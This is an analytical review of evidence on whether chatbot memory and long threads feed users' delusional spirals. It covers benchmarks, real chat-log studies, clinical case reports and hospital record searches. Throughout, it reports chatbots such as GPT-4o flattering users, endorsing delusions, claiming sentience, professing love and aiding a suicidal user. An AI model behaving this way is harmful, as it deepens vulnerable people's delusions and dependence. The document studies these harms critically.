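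Researchers could easily test the chatbot's side directly, without involving patients. They could have a memory service extract notes from the conversation between Lee and Anima, then send the same test messages to a model that has read only the notes. If GPT-4o's risk score stayed near where it was after 116 turns, opening a new thread with memory on would have given Lee little protection. If the score fell back to where it was with no prior conversation, memory would have carried over very little of the danger.

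The experiments also share a weakness, because they access models through the developer interface and supply the memories themselves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared that interface with the ChatGPT chat interface that the public uses. The study ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through each interface. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every conversation. The same models behaved very differently depending on the interface. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less.

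The chat interface adds OpenAI's standing instructions and can add memory, so we can't tell whether either one caused the differences that *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports. To measure how much memory contributes, researchers could repeat the conversations in the chat interface with memory on and then off, using accounts with the same history.

### A chatbot that seems to know the user

The evidence that recalled details draw people in is mostly testimony, such as users' memories of the April 2025 launch, and expert opinion. In Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, Allison LoPilato, who treats adolescents at Emory University, says that chatbots can seem to understand people because they gather information about them, and that this can trick people into "a sense of alliance and trust". The philosopher Lucy Osler, quoted by Harrison Dupré,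 warns that this degree of personalization can confirm the stories people tell about themselves and make those stories "sound more real".

Jain and colleagues provide some experimental support. After the two weeks, they had models guess each student's political views from the thread. Students rated the guess as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. They also rated how closely the models' explanations of political issues matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving the models the thread made no significant difference on average. But when a model guessed a student's views very accurately, its explanations matched those views a quarter to half a point more closely than when it could infer nothing. The models read the full threads, so the result concerns what a chatbot can learn about someone, not memory itself.

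Remembering personal details can also make a chatbot seem like a worse listener. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning a summer trip. Harrison Dupré reports that it kept steering unrelated conversations back to his marriage for weeks and months afterwards, even though he complained. Someone in a spiral might instead take an unexpected reference to his past as a sign of special insight, particularly if he didn't know that memory was on. This is speculation, but it could be tested.

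Pulipaka and colleagues call such intrusions cross-domain leakage and also built 200 test cases for them. The median failure rate was 53%. Using memories about education and formative experiences to answer questions about health was among the worst combinations, with a failure rate of 61%. GPT-4o failed 13% of the leakage cases, the second-lowest rate of the 18 models, but it also overlooked useful memories more often than most. Some users say ChatGPT returned repeatedly to painful moments in their lives. If it did, the cause may be how OpenAI's product chose and presented the memories, since GPT-4o itself was not unusually prone to bringing them up.

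Augustin and colleagues include personalization in their theory of an "amplification spiral". As Harrison Dupré explains in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, three chatbot behaviors combine to elaborate a false belief that a listener would otherwise question: chatbots mirror the user's language, highly personalize their replies (the psychiatrists call this "hyperpersonalization"), and avoid contradiction. The theory draws on existing research, including the study of chat logs from people who had been through spirals, and its proponents present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

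As these press accounts describe it, the theory doesn't separate stored memory from personalization within a thread. Hindustan Times says in one place that chatbots base personalized replies on prior conversations, and in another that personalization builds up over lengthy conversations. Augustin's own example is that chatbots rephrase and extend what users tell them, and assure users that they are unique and that their ideas have great implications. He sees in this "an element of hyperpersonalization that sycophancy alone cannot account for". But a chatbot can do all of this in one thread with memory off, so even if the theory is right, it gives no estimate of what memory adds.

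In a lawsuit over Austin Gordon's death, his family alleges that memory, sycophancy and a humanlike manner together made GPT-4o a "far more dangerous product". A court could accept this claim without deciding how much each feature contributed, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of memory either. OpenAI has defended its safety efforts in response to such suits and has since retired GPT-4o.

The logs of Gordon's last conversation are better evidence than the allegation. If they are accurate, ChatGPT used details from earlier threads while helping him write what the suit calls a "suicide lullaby". We can't tell from them whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had remembered nothing, because it would still have been sycophantic and humanlike. His case, as reported, also doesn't centre on a false belief, so it is more relevant to emotional dependence than to delusion, though the two often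 occur together.

### Can a spiral happen without memory?

If people went through belief spirals when the chatbot had no stored information about them, memory can't be a necessary cause, even if it amplifies the spirals. The dates of reported cases only partly settle whether this happened. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that in March, apparently of 2025, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about her son's "delusional breakdown". By her account, the chatbot had urged him to come off his medication and to ignore what his parents said. His breakdown and the strange emails that reached OpenAI's leaders the same month came too early for chat-history reference to have contributed, but his account may already have contained saved memories.

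A spiral from 2023 would be better evidence that spirals can happen without memory, because ChatGPT had no memory then. Østergaard knew of no verified case that year. This doesn't show that memory is necessary, though, since the chatbots of 2023 also had small context windows, far fewer users and different training.

Spirals on other companies' products don't settle what memory adds either, because many of those products also have memory. Pulipaka and colleagues list Gemini and Claude, along with ChatGPT, as products that now keep information between conversations, and Jain and colleagues note that the Meta AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram to tailor its replies. To count as a spiral without memory, a case would need a record of the product's version and the user's settings at the time.

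Tests with simulated users avoid this uncertainty because the model receives only the current conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, psychosis-bench, which consists of 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. In the first three turns, the user is lonely, curious or anxious. A delusion emerges in the next three turns and hardens in the three after that, and by the end the user is asking for help to act on it. The scripts form eight pairs. In each pair, one user states the delusion and any harmful plan openly, while the other disguises them as ordinary requests.

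Au Yeung and colleagues ran the scripts on eight models and had GPT-4o-mini score each reply from the fourth turn onwards. A reply scored 0 if it challenged the delusion, 2 if it confirmed or elaborated it, and 1 if it did neither. The average was 0.91, close to the neutral score of 1, but the standard deviation was 0.88. Because only three scores were possible, these figures imply that about 44% of replies challenged the delusion, about 35% confirmed or elaborated it, and only about 22% did neither.

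Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average, 0.26, followed by GPT-5 with 0.42. GPT-4o averaged 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. The models confirmed delusions more often when the user disguised them. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help.

Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, tests chatbots with a simulated user. According to The Decoder, Kimi-K2, another model, plays a trusting and easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored over 86 points for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. None of the models had memory across conversations, so memory can't explain the gap.

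The simulated user's personality also affects the results. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users, and concludes that the model is susceptible specifically to the "seeker" personality. The model also had the best scores on psychosis-bench. A chatbot may therefore resist distressed users but still give in to enthusiastic ones.

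These tests show that a chatbot doesn't need memory across conversations to play its part in a spiral, since many models confirm a delusion within twelve turns of a single thread. But neither test can show that the replies would have convinced a real person. In psychosis-bench, the user sends the same next message whether the chatbot has agreed or objected, and in Spiral-Bench, Paech told Kimi-K2 to play the seeker as gullible.

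The tests are also very short compared with the delusions they imitate, which often develop over hundreds or thousands of exchanges, as Nicholls and colleagues point out. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks can't detect a cumulative decline into psychosis, and tests fifteen models on a scripted 30-message conversation in which the user gradually deteriorates. Even that might correspond to a single evening of a real spiral. Memory could be irrelevant on the first evening and still matter in the third month, when the user has opened dozens of threads and, without memory, might have had to explain the whole story again in each one.

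Without memory, a determined user can still explain the story again in a new conversation or paste in old text. Other people can also keep the story going. Nicholls and colleagues describe online "spiral" networks, estimated to have thousands of participants, whose members talk to chatbots about consciousness and spiritual awakening and treat the replies as revelations. A member who switched memory off could still bring the group's writings into the next conversation.

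## What do the transcripts of real spirals show?

Logs of real conversations, unlike experiments with invented users, show how much people wrote during a spiral and how they divided it between threads. Moore and colleagues obtained logs of 391,562 messages in 4,761 threads from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so all 19 contain them.

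### How the researchers read the logs

The researchers read through the logs and drew up 28 codes, each defining something a user or a chatbot might write, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient. They had too many messages to label by hand, so they used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score each message from 0 to 10 on the codes that applied to it. They counted a code as present if its score was at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

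To check the model, three researchers labelled each of 560 messages. The model's labels matched the majority's 77.9% of the time. Most of its errors were false positives. It flagged 116 of the 369 messages that the majority thought did not fit a code, but missed only 8 of the 191 that the majority thought did. The test was bound to turn up many false positives because the model had already flagged half of the 560 messages.

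Some codes were much more reliable than others. People confirmed 13 of the 14 messages flagged for the chatbot claiming sentience and 9 of the 12 flagged for it endorsing a delusion. They confirmed only 4 of the 13 flagged for it attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, so the true share of those messages is probably well below the reported 37.5%.

The paper's introduction puts the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 80%, but the caption of its main chart puts it at more than 70%. The lower figure is safer to use, and it is the only one Moore and colleagues give in a later online summary. Even the lower figure covers more than siding with the user, because it also includes ordinary encouragement and replies that restate what the user wrote (36.3% of chatbot messages).

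The code closest to validation marks messages that endorse a delusion. In their companion study of the same logs, Mehta and colleagues report that 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages did this. The gap doesn't prove that the chatbots were leading the users, because a long reply has more room for a delusional sentence than a short question.

Among messages with a recorded model, GPT-4o wrote 81% and GPT-5 wrote 11.8%. Moore and colleagues say they have too little data to compare the two, so we can't tell from the logs how much shorter or rarer these spirals would have been with a less sycophantic model.

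### Long threads, and many of them

The median thread has 14 messages, but the mean is about 82, because a minority of threads are enormous. The shorter half of the threads holds at most 9% of all messages. Users had about 250 threads each on average, though the median user had 120. Four of the largest logs show how differently people used the chatbot:

| Log | Threads | Messages | Median thread | Longest thread |
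|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 984 | 121,415 | 31 messages | 1,418 messages |
| Second | 323 | 67,759 | 106 messages | 5,067 messages |
| Third | 83 | 32,353 | 196 messages | 1,161 messages |
| Fifth | 527 | 25,657 | 6 messages | 1,542 messages |

Fourteen of the 19 logs contain more than one thread. The longest thread in each of these logs has at least 561 messages but makes up at most 19% of the log. Together, these 14 threads hold about 5% of these users' messages. If the delusions ran through much of what these people wrote, they must have continued from one thread to another many times, so the accumulated context of a single thread can't have sustained them alone.

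The paper does not report how delusional each thread was, and many of the short ones were probably about everyday matters. But a typical thread in the third log was nearly as long as the whole conversation between Lee and Anima, which was long enough to make GPT-4o much riskier. That user had dozens of very long threads, so neither length nor carry-over between threads can be ruled out as a cause.

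The other five logs consist of a single thread each, but they may not show that one thread is enough for a spiral. All five reached the researchers as PDF or Word files, whereas most of the larger logs were ChatGPT data exports, so these five users may have had other threads and sent only the one that worried them most.

Some threads were too long to fit in the model's context window. GPT-4o's window holds about 1,000 messages if their average length matches that of the Lee conversation, and ten of the 19 users had a thread longer than that. By the end of the longest thread, which had 5,067 messages, the model could have used only about the last fifth. Older material could influence its replies only if the user or ChatGPT had repeated it since, or if ChatGPT had saved it as a memory.

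The dates in the logs would allow a rough test of memory's role. Eleven logs have dates, and the shortest covers 346 days. The survey closed in January 2026, so all 11 almost certainly begin before OpenAI launched chat-history reference on 10 April 2025. Four of them span 882 days or more and must also continue past the launch, because ChatGPT was not released until November 2022.

A researcher could compare the chatbot's first few replies in these users' new threads before and after that date. Little context has accumulated that early in a thread, so a sudden increase in endorsed delusions would point to memory as the cause, provided it came before the sycophantic update two weeks later. Moore and colleagues do not make this comparison, and with so few users it could only suggest an answer.

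### Does romance make conversations longer?

Moore and colleagues found that when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, this predicted that the rest of the thread would be more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient also predicted longer threads. The calculation can't show whether such messages keep people talking.

For each message, the researchers counted how many messages remained in the thread and adjusted for the message's relative position. At a given relative position, the number remaining depends only on the thread's total length. Halfway through, for example, 50 messages remain in a thread of 100 and 500 in a thread of 1,000. The result therefore means that romantic messages are more common in long threads. It could have been the same if every declaration of love had come after the thread was already long.

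Differences between people could also produce the link between romance and longer threads. The calculation does not compare threads from the same user, so if people who flirt with chatbots also tend to write long threads, romance will seem to lengthen them. The heaviest users do seem to have had a higher proportion of romantic messages. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in about 22% of all chatbot messages, but the average per participant was only 9%.

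A better test would take all of one user's threads that reached 50 messages and compare those in which the chatbot had already claimed to be sentient with the rest. If the threads with the claim went on longer, the claim would at least have come before the extra length, though the user's mood that day could still explain both.

A memory feature that brings back an affectionate persona in each new thread would do more harm if affection keeps people talking than if long threads produce the affection. In the second case, starting new threads might prevent the affection, as long as neither memory nor the user brought the persona back.

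### Carrying a chatbot over by hand

Six of the 19 logs contain rituals, some of which helped users take "their" chatbot from one thread to the next. One participant devised a greeting, "the wave is fleeting", to check that the same chatbot was answering. A participant who pasted a ritual message into successive threads kept revising it, and the chatbot claimed the message had caused "emergent behavior".

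Pasted text can replace much of what the memory feature does, but the user chooses what to paste, and someone who wants a persona back is unlikely to include the chatbot's objections to it. The pasted text may then have the same bias as the commercial memory notes that left out most of what the assistant said.

Pasted text complicates any comparison between people with memory on and people with it off. If users who turn memory off paste in pages about the chatbot's awakening, turning it off will seem to make little difference, even if carried-over text is sustaining the spiral. An experiment on memory would have to record what participants pasted.

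The rituals also show that people sometimes carried context over because they already believed the chatbot had a personality to preserve. In those cases the carried-over text was at least partly a result of the spiral, although it may also have prolonged the spiral.

A chatbot's lack of memory may also do harm. Participants often feared that a company would erase their "unique", "conscious" chatbot, and to the researchers, this fear seemed to feed delusions about AI developers. One participant came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, and later died by suicide. Without memory, a chatbot starts every new thread with no record of the user, and a user who believes it is alive may take this as proof that someone has harmed it. Turning memory off mid-spiral could therefore make the chatbot's replies less delusional but give the user something new to fear.

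### Allan Brooks's million words

Allan Brooks's case shows how quickly this much text can build up. Brooks, a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a new form of mathematics. Fortune (2025) reports that his exchange with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, and that ChatGPT led him to believe the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. The spiral lasted about three weeks, so if the 300 hours fell within that time, he spent about 14 hours a day on the exchange.

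Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission and published a long analysis. Futurism reports that they cover roughly a month, which would lower the average to about 10 hours a day. Either figure leaves little time for sleep, work or other people, so the heavy use may have contributed to his paranoia.

Fortune calls the exchange "a conversation" and Futurism writes of "exchanges", but either word could describe one thread or many. Either way, the context window can't have held everything, because a million words is about 1.4 million tokens, more than ten times what GPT-4o can process at once. If Brooks used a single thread with that model, the start of his discovery was outside the window for most of the three weeks. If he used many, the discovery had to enter each new thread through memory, pasted text or his own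 retelling.

According to the New York Times, as summarised by Fortune, Brooks got out of his spiral with help from Google's Gemini. This resembles opening a new thread mid-spiral as a test, except that he also changed the model. Gemini had none of the million words in its context, had no ChatGPT memories of him and had been trained differently. Any of these differences could have made it more sceptical.

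Gemini may well have helped Brooks more because it hadn't read everything that ChatGPT had. A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, became much riskier after reading the conversation of Lee, an invented user. Applying that result to Brooks is only a guess, since both the model version and the user were different, but it fits the evidence that an outside opinion is most useful when the outsider hasn't absorbed the story.

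### Who drives the delusion?

Brooks might have become deluded without encouragement, with ChatGPT merely echoing him. Mehta and colleagues tested this across the 19 logs by fitting one statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other, and another in which only the user influences the chatbot.

The two-way model fitted the logs much better. The test statistic for the improvement was 2,988, where about 8 would have been significant. But with 390,000 messages, even a weak influence would pass this test, so the size of the influence is more informative. On average, the chatbot's earlier endorsements raised the odds that the user's next message would endorse a delusion by nearly half, about as much as the user's own earlier endorsements did.

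Like the estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself, these are patterns over time and don't prove cause. The labels also describe only what people wrote. A user may write "yes, the lattice is real" just to keep a story going, or may privately believe far more than they write.

Summaries of individual logs suggest that the chatbots did more than echo users. One participant's belief that they had invented a way to see into the future began with the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics. In another log, the user asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot devised a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. A third user presented articles and other people's accounts as evidence against AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed that evidence. But other participants supplied the ideas themselves, including one who gave the chatbot a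 large amount of text about AI consciousness.

The statistical model offers little evidence about memory. Even the longest-lasting influence, the chatbot's on itself, falls to less than 1% of its initial strength after 20 replies. The model can describe how a delusion keeps going within one sitting, when new endorsements arrive before the old ones fade, but it has no separate term for what brings the delusion back when the user opens a new thread days later.

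### Replaying the logs on other models

Researchers can use transcripts of real spirals to test how other chatbots respond to the same messages. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 users, most of whose chats had been with GPT-4o. For each user message, the researchers gave other models the original conversation up to that point and had GPT-5.1 judge the reply. They never added the new replies to the conversation.

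The rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the delusion or claiming sentience, varied widely between models. It was 86.2% in the original replies. On the same text, it was 11.2% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. GPT-4o's rate was 50.3% when the researchers ran it again, and the rate for GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, was 32.3%.

Adding earlier messages from the same thread made replies worse, but by less. With 350 more messages, replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and the rate of relationship talk, such as professing love, by about 6. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

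Those estimates control for how often the chatbot had behaved the same way earlier in the thread, so the model was doing more than continuing its own pattern. But they don't control for what the user had written. A 350-message thread may have a more desperate user, so the apparent effect of length may partly be an effect of desperation. Even if length caused the whole effect, 350 messages at 4 points per 100 would add about 14 points, far less than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok.

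The rerun of GPT-4o is the closest these logs come to a measurement of memory:

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

The rerun had no memory from other threads, which Moore and colleagues mention as one possible reason for the gap. It also lacked OpenAI's standing instructions and everything in the thread before the chosen stretch, and it may have used a different version of GPT-4o. A quarter of the original replies came from models not named in the logs.

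The team picked stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had misbehaved, which would have produced a gap even if memory had no effect. Suppose GPT-4o endorses a delusion in half of its possible replies to a certain message. If researchers keep only the replies that did, the original replies score 100% and a rerun scores about 50%, with or without memory. The 36-point difference in delusional behaviour therefore can't be used as an estimate of memory's effect.

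The researchers could make the comparison fairer by choosing stretches of conversation based on what the user wrote, without looking at the original replies. They could then rerun GPT-4o with the full thread, and again with the user's saved memories added. If adding the memories closed much of the remaining gap between the new and original replies, the memories probably contributed to the originals. This would require a record of what ChatGPT had saved about each user at the time.

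### What the exported logs leave out

The logs, as Moore and colleagues analysed them, contain no record of ChatGPT's memory text. ChatGPT's exports include entries marked as hidden from the user, which typically hold system, tool or context messages. The researchers omitted these entries, though they noted that such messages can influence the visible reply. If any memory text was stored there, they left it out, so it might be worth checking the original files.

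It is often impossible to tell from the visible text whether memory was on. A chatbot that mentions a user's divorce in the first reply of a new thread has probably drawn on memory or on instructions the user wrote. The lack of any mention doesn't show that memory was off, since the chatbot may have received a note about the divorce and not used it.

The exports also contain more replies than the researchers counted. When a user edits a message or asks for a different reply, the thread splits into branches. The researchers analysed only one branch, where possible the one the user ended on. Someone who rejected four cautious replies and continued from an enthusiastic fifth would look like someone whose chatbot had agreed at once. The branches left out of the analysis could show how often users sought agreement.

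The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group. All 19 logs come from people who were harmed, and the researchers excluded those without signs of delusion. Unharmed heavy users may also have had hundreds of threads, some with more than 1,000 messages, and ChatGPT may also have affirmed most of what they wrote in 2025. In that case, long threads and sycophancy would be common in heavy use, and something else would have to explain why these 19 people spiralled and the others did not.

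In 2025, The Wall Street Journal searched 96,000 shared ChatGPT transcripts, a far larger pool that did not depend on people reporting harm to researchers. But people choose which conversations to share, and a shared transcript is normally a single thread. It can show a delusion developing in that thread, but not the user's other threads or memory settings.

A more useful collection would include logs from people who wrote just as much and stayed well. Each donor would add their saved memories and say when they had turned memory on or off. Researchers could then match harmed and unharmed users by how much they wrote each week and which model they used, and check whether those who spiralled were more likely to have had memory on. Matching would not remove differences in users' vulnerability, so donors would also have to describe their health and their lives before the spiral.

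## How much depends on the user?

Psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot can make a healthy person deluded or can only worsen an illness that has already begun. If it can only worsen an illness, memory, long threads and sycophancy matter mainly for a small group of people at high risk. They endanger far more people if healthy users can become deluded too.

Those who take the first view see the chatbot as the latest of many technologies to feature in delusions. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new inventions into their delusions. Torous says in the Harvard Gazette that some patients believe the television is talking to them, yet nobody concludes that television causes psychosis. He finds chatbots harder to dismiss because they do answer, but warns that press reports may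 leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts.

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, take the second view, arguing in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that people with no history of psychosis can sometimes develop delusions during immersive chatbot use. Augustin and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may help to build a delusion, whereas older technologies such as television only featured in them.

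A chatbot can also cause a delusion in someone who was already vulnerable. Kwame McKenzie, of the Center for Addiction and Mental Health, says in Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, a Romanian news report, that people in the early stages of psychosis may be at greater risk. He adds that many people with pre-psychotic thinking never develop the illness. A chatbot could therefore cause a delusion in one of them that would otherwise never have formed.

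So even if nearly all patients turn out to have a history, that is little evidence of how much the product contributed. Take the earlier invented example of 100,000 users, in which 100 of the 10,000 vulnerable users and 9 of the other 90,000 would spiral. If a memory feature doubled everyone's risk, those numbers would rise to 200 and 18. Vulnerable users make up 92% of the cases either way, so a psychiatrist couldn't tell from the patients' histories whether memory had caused half of the spirals or none.

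### Press cases and case reports

Morrin and his colleagues turned to press reports because they had seen chatbots affirm their own patients' delusions but found no published clinical cases. Their collection ranges from about 15 to 20 cases, depending on the version. Au Yeung and colleagues caution that the 17 cases in an early version were not clinically validated. In many of the stories, users began with practical tasks and ended up with a spiritual revelation, a belief that the AI was conscious or godlike, or a romantic attachment to it.

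Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues state in a 2026 conference abstract, *Delusions by design?*, that sycophancy and memory features reinforced people's conviction. This is one of the few places where clinicians name memory, but the abstract does not compare users who had memory on with users who had it off. It concludes that chatbots reinforce delusions but have not been shown to induce new schizophrenia. New schizophrenia is a demanding test because a diagnosis normally requires at least six months of symptoms, and many reported spirals lasted only weeks. Morrin is more cautious in his 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, where, according to Știrile ProTV, he wrote that it is unclear whether chatbots can bring on a new psychosis in someone with no existing vulnerability.

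Clinical case reports give more of the medical background. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She had depression and anxiety, took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had just been awake for 36 hours on call when she first used GPT-4o. She asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were appearing in real life. After another sleepless night using the chatbot, she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him.

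Pierre and colleagues read her logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped to form the delusion. But she relapsed three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, resumed the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. By then ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. She had lost sleep and was taking a stimulant both times, but the chatbot strongly encouraged her only the first time. This suggests that her vulnerability was the main cause, although the belief that returned was the one she had developed with GPT-4o.

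Memory can't have contributed much to her first episode, because she was hospitalized so soon after her first conversation with the chatbot that it had few earlier ones to draw on. By the time she relapsed, she had spent months talking to a persona she called Alfred, and earlier conversations could have shaped its replies. Pierre and colleagues do not say whether she had memory turned on.

The case of a Danish student in his twenties comes closer to one without prior vulnerability. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs and, according to his smartwatch, generally slept about eight hours a night. He was under strain, though, with a thesis to finish and both parents seriously ill. About three months before he went into hospital, he gave ChatGPT some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel that ChatGPT knew him.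 Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025.

Seven months after leaving hospital, he was free of symptoms and working full-time. He is sure that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and his doctors agree that it contributed. Nobody can check whether he would have fallen ill anyway, and first manic episodes often occur at his age in people who have never used a chatbot. If he was well beforehand, his case shows that a healthy person can spiral, just as a perfectly rational user can in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues.

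When the family of a man in Denmark first noticed a change in him, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on past chats was probably not yet available there. He felt that ChatGPT knew him because he had uploaded his diary. A user can therefore get the intimacy that people blame on memory by supplying personal material all at once.

In other cases the chatbot is one of several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not as the primary cause. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Enya Aquilina (2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. After a week of total insomnia, she arrived at hospital with a mild fever and fluctuating confusion, which can indicate a physical illness, and her doctors ordered extensive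 tests.

### What two hospital systems found

Individual cases are published because they are striking, so they can't show how common the problem is or whom it usually affects. Østergaard's group avoided some of that selection by searching the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that 38 of these patients seemed to have been harmed by using a chatbot. Delusions were the largest category, with 11 patients. Others had suicidal thoughts or an eating disorder.

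Østergaard thinks the 38 patients are a small share of the total, because the search could find a patient only if someone had mentioned the chatbot in the notes. He also thinks part of the increase over time reflects staff becoming more aware of the technology. Everyone in the study was a psychiatric patient, so it can't show whether healthy people are at risk, and the researchers stress that it doesn't prove causation.

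The records run from September 2022 to 12 June 2025, and chat-history reference was unavailable in Denmark for almost all of that time. It probably did not contribute to most of the 38 cases, although some of the patients may have had saved memories.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran a similar search after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the patients' notes for AI-related words, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes, which left 73 people. In 28 of them,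 chatbot use had worsened the psychosis, a pattern the researchers call "AI psychosis". Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

| | Psychosis worsened by a chatbot (28) | Delusions about AI, no documented use (28) | Harmless use (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 24 | 22 | 16 |
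| History of psychiatric medication | 25 | 24 | 16 |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 | 22 | 14 |

The 17 first episodes are the 61% in the subtitle of Dolan (2026), *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. That figure does not show that chatbots make healthy people ill, because someone having a first psychotic episode may already have had another mental illness. Only 4 of the 28 patients had no history of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients had some. By the same reasoning, at least 5 of the 17 had already stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

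Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 cases by the part the chatbot had played, using categories proposed by Torous and his co-authors. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the subject of the delusion in 6, and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. One case fitted no category. The category closest to a belief spiral is "coauthor", in which the user and chatbot develop a harmful story together. No case was placed in it, probably because the researchers read clinicians' notes rather than chat logs. A note that says "patient reports that ChatGPT confirmed his beliefs" would look like worsened symptoms even if the two had spent a month building the beliefs together.

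The high share of first episodes may also partly reflect how clinicians take notes. Doctors ask newly psychotic patients what changed in recent weeks, and a chatbot may come up. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years has a much longer record, with more chances for an incidental mention of a chatbot, such as using one for recipes. This would produce more first episodes in the first group than in the third even if chatbots were equally dangerous to new and long-term patients. The finding still fits McKenzie's view that people in the early stages of psychosis are at particular risk.

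Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That is about one a month in a very large hospital system, which may be why Torous waited for a surge in cases and never saw one, while clinicians elsewhere saw an increase. The other four cases are more useful for judging the role of memory. They must date from a time when few ChatGPT users had any memory feature, so a chatbot could apparently worsen psychosis without one. This evidence is not conclusive, because the notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases and some of the early patients may have used a companion app with its own memory.

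### From 0.07% to a number of people

OpenAI can observe its users directly instead of relying on doctors' records. In October 2025 it put the share of weekly users who show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency at 0.07%, a figure that Bergson and colleagues cite. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so that is about 560,000 people in one week. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* gives the percentage as monthly, which could understate the problem because different people may show signs in different weeks.

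Psychosis is common enough that OpenAI's figure of roughly half a million people does not by itself suggest an epidemic. Schizophrenia alone is usually estimated to affect about 1 in 300 people worldwide. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have it, nearly five times OpenAI's number. Bipolar disorder, which causes mania, would add millions more.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that chatbots are harmless. One is the number of people with a diagnosis, and the other is the number whose messages contained possible signs during one week. Most people with a diagnosis are not in crisis in any given week and may never mention their symptoms to a chatbot. To compare the figures, we would need to know how many people with an existing illness would show such signs anyway.

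For schizophrenia alone, if the answer is 10%, existing illness would account for 0.033% of users, and the remaining 0.037%, nearly 300,000 people, would need another explanation. If the answer is 30%, it would account for 0.1%, more than OpenAI found. Nobody has published the true percentage, so OpenAI's figure is consistent with chatbots causing about half of these crises or none of them.

Detection errors add to the uncertainty, as they do in any search for something rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged only 1 in 2,000 unaffected users, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week, and most of the 560,000 flagged users would not be in crisis. Any cases the method missed would add to the true number.

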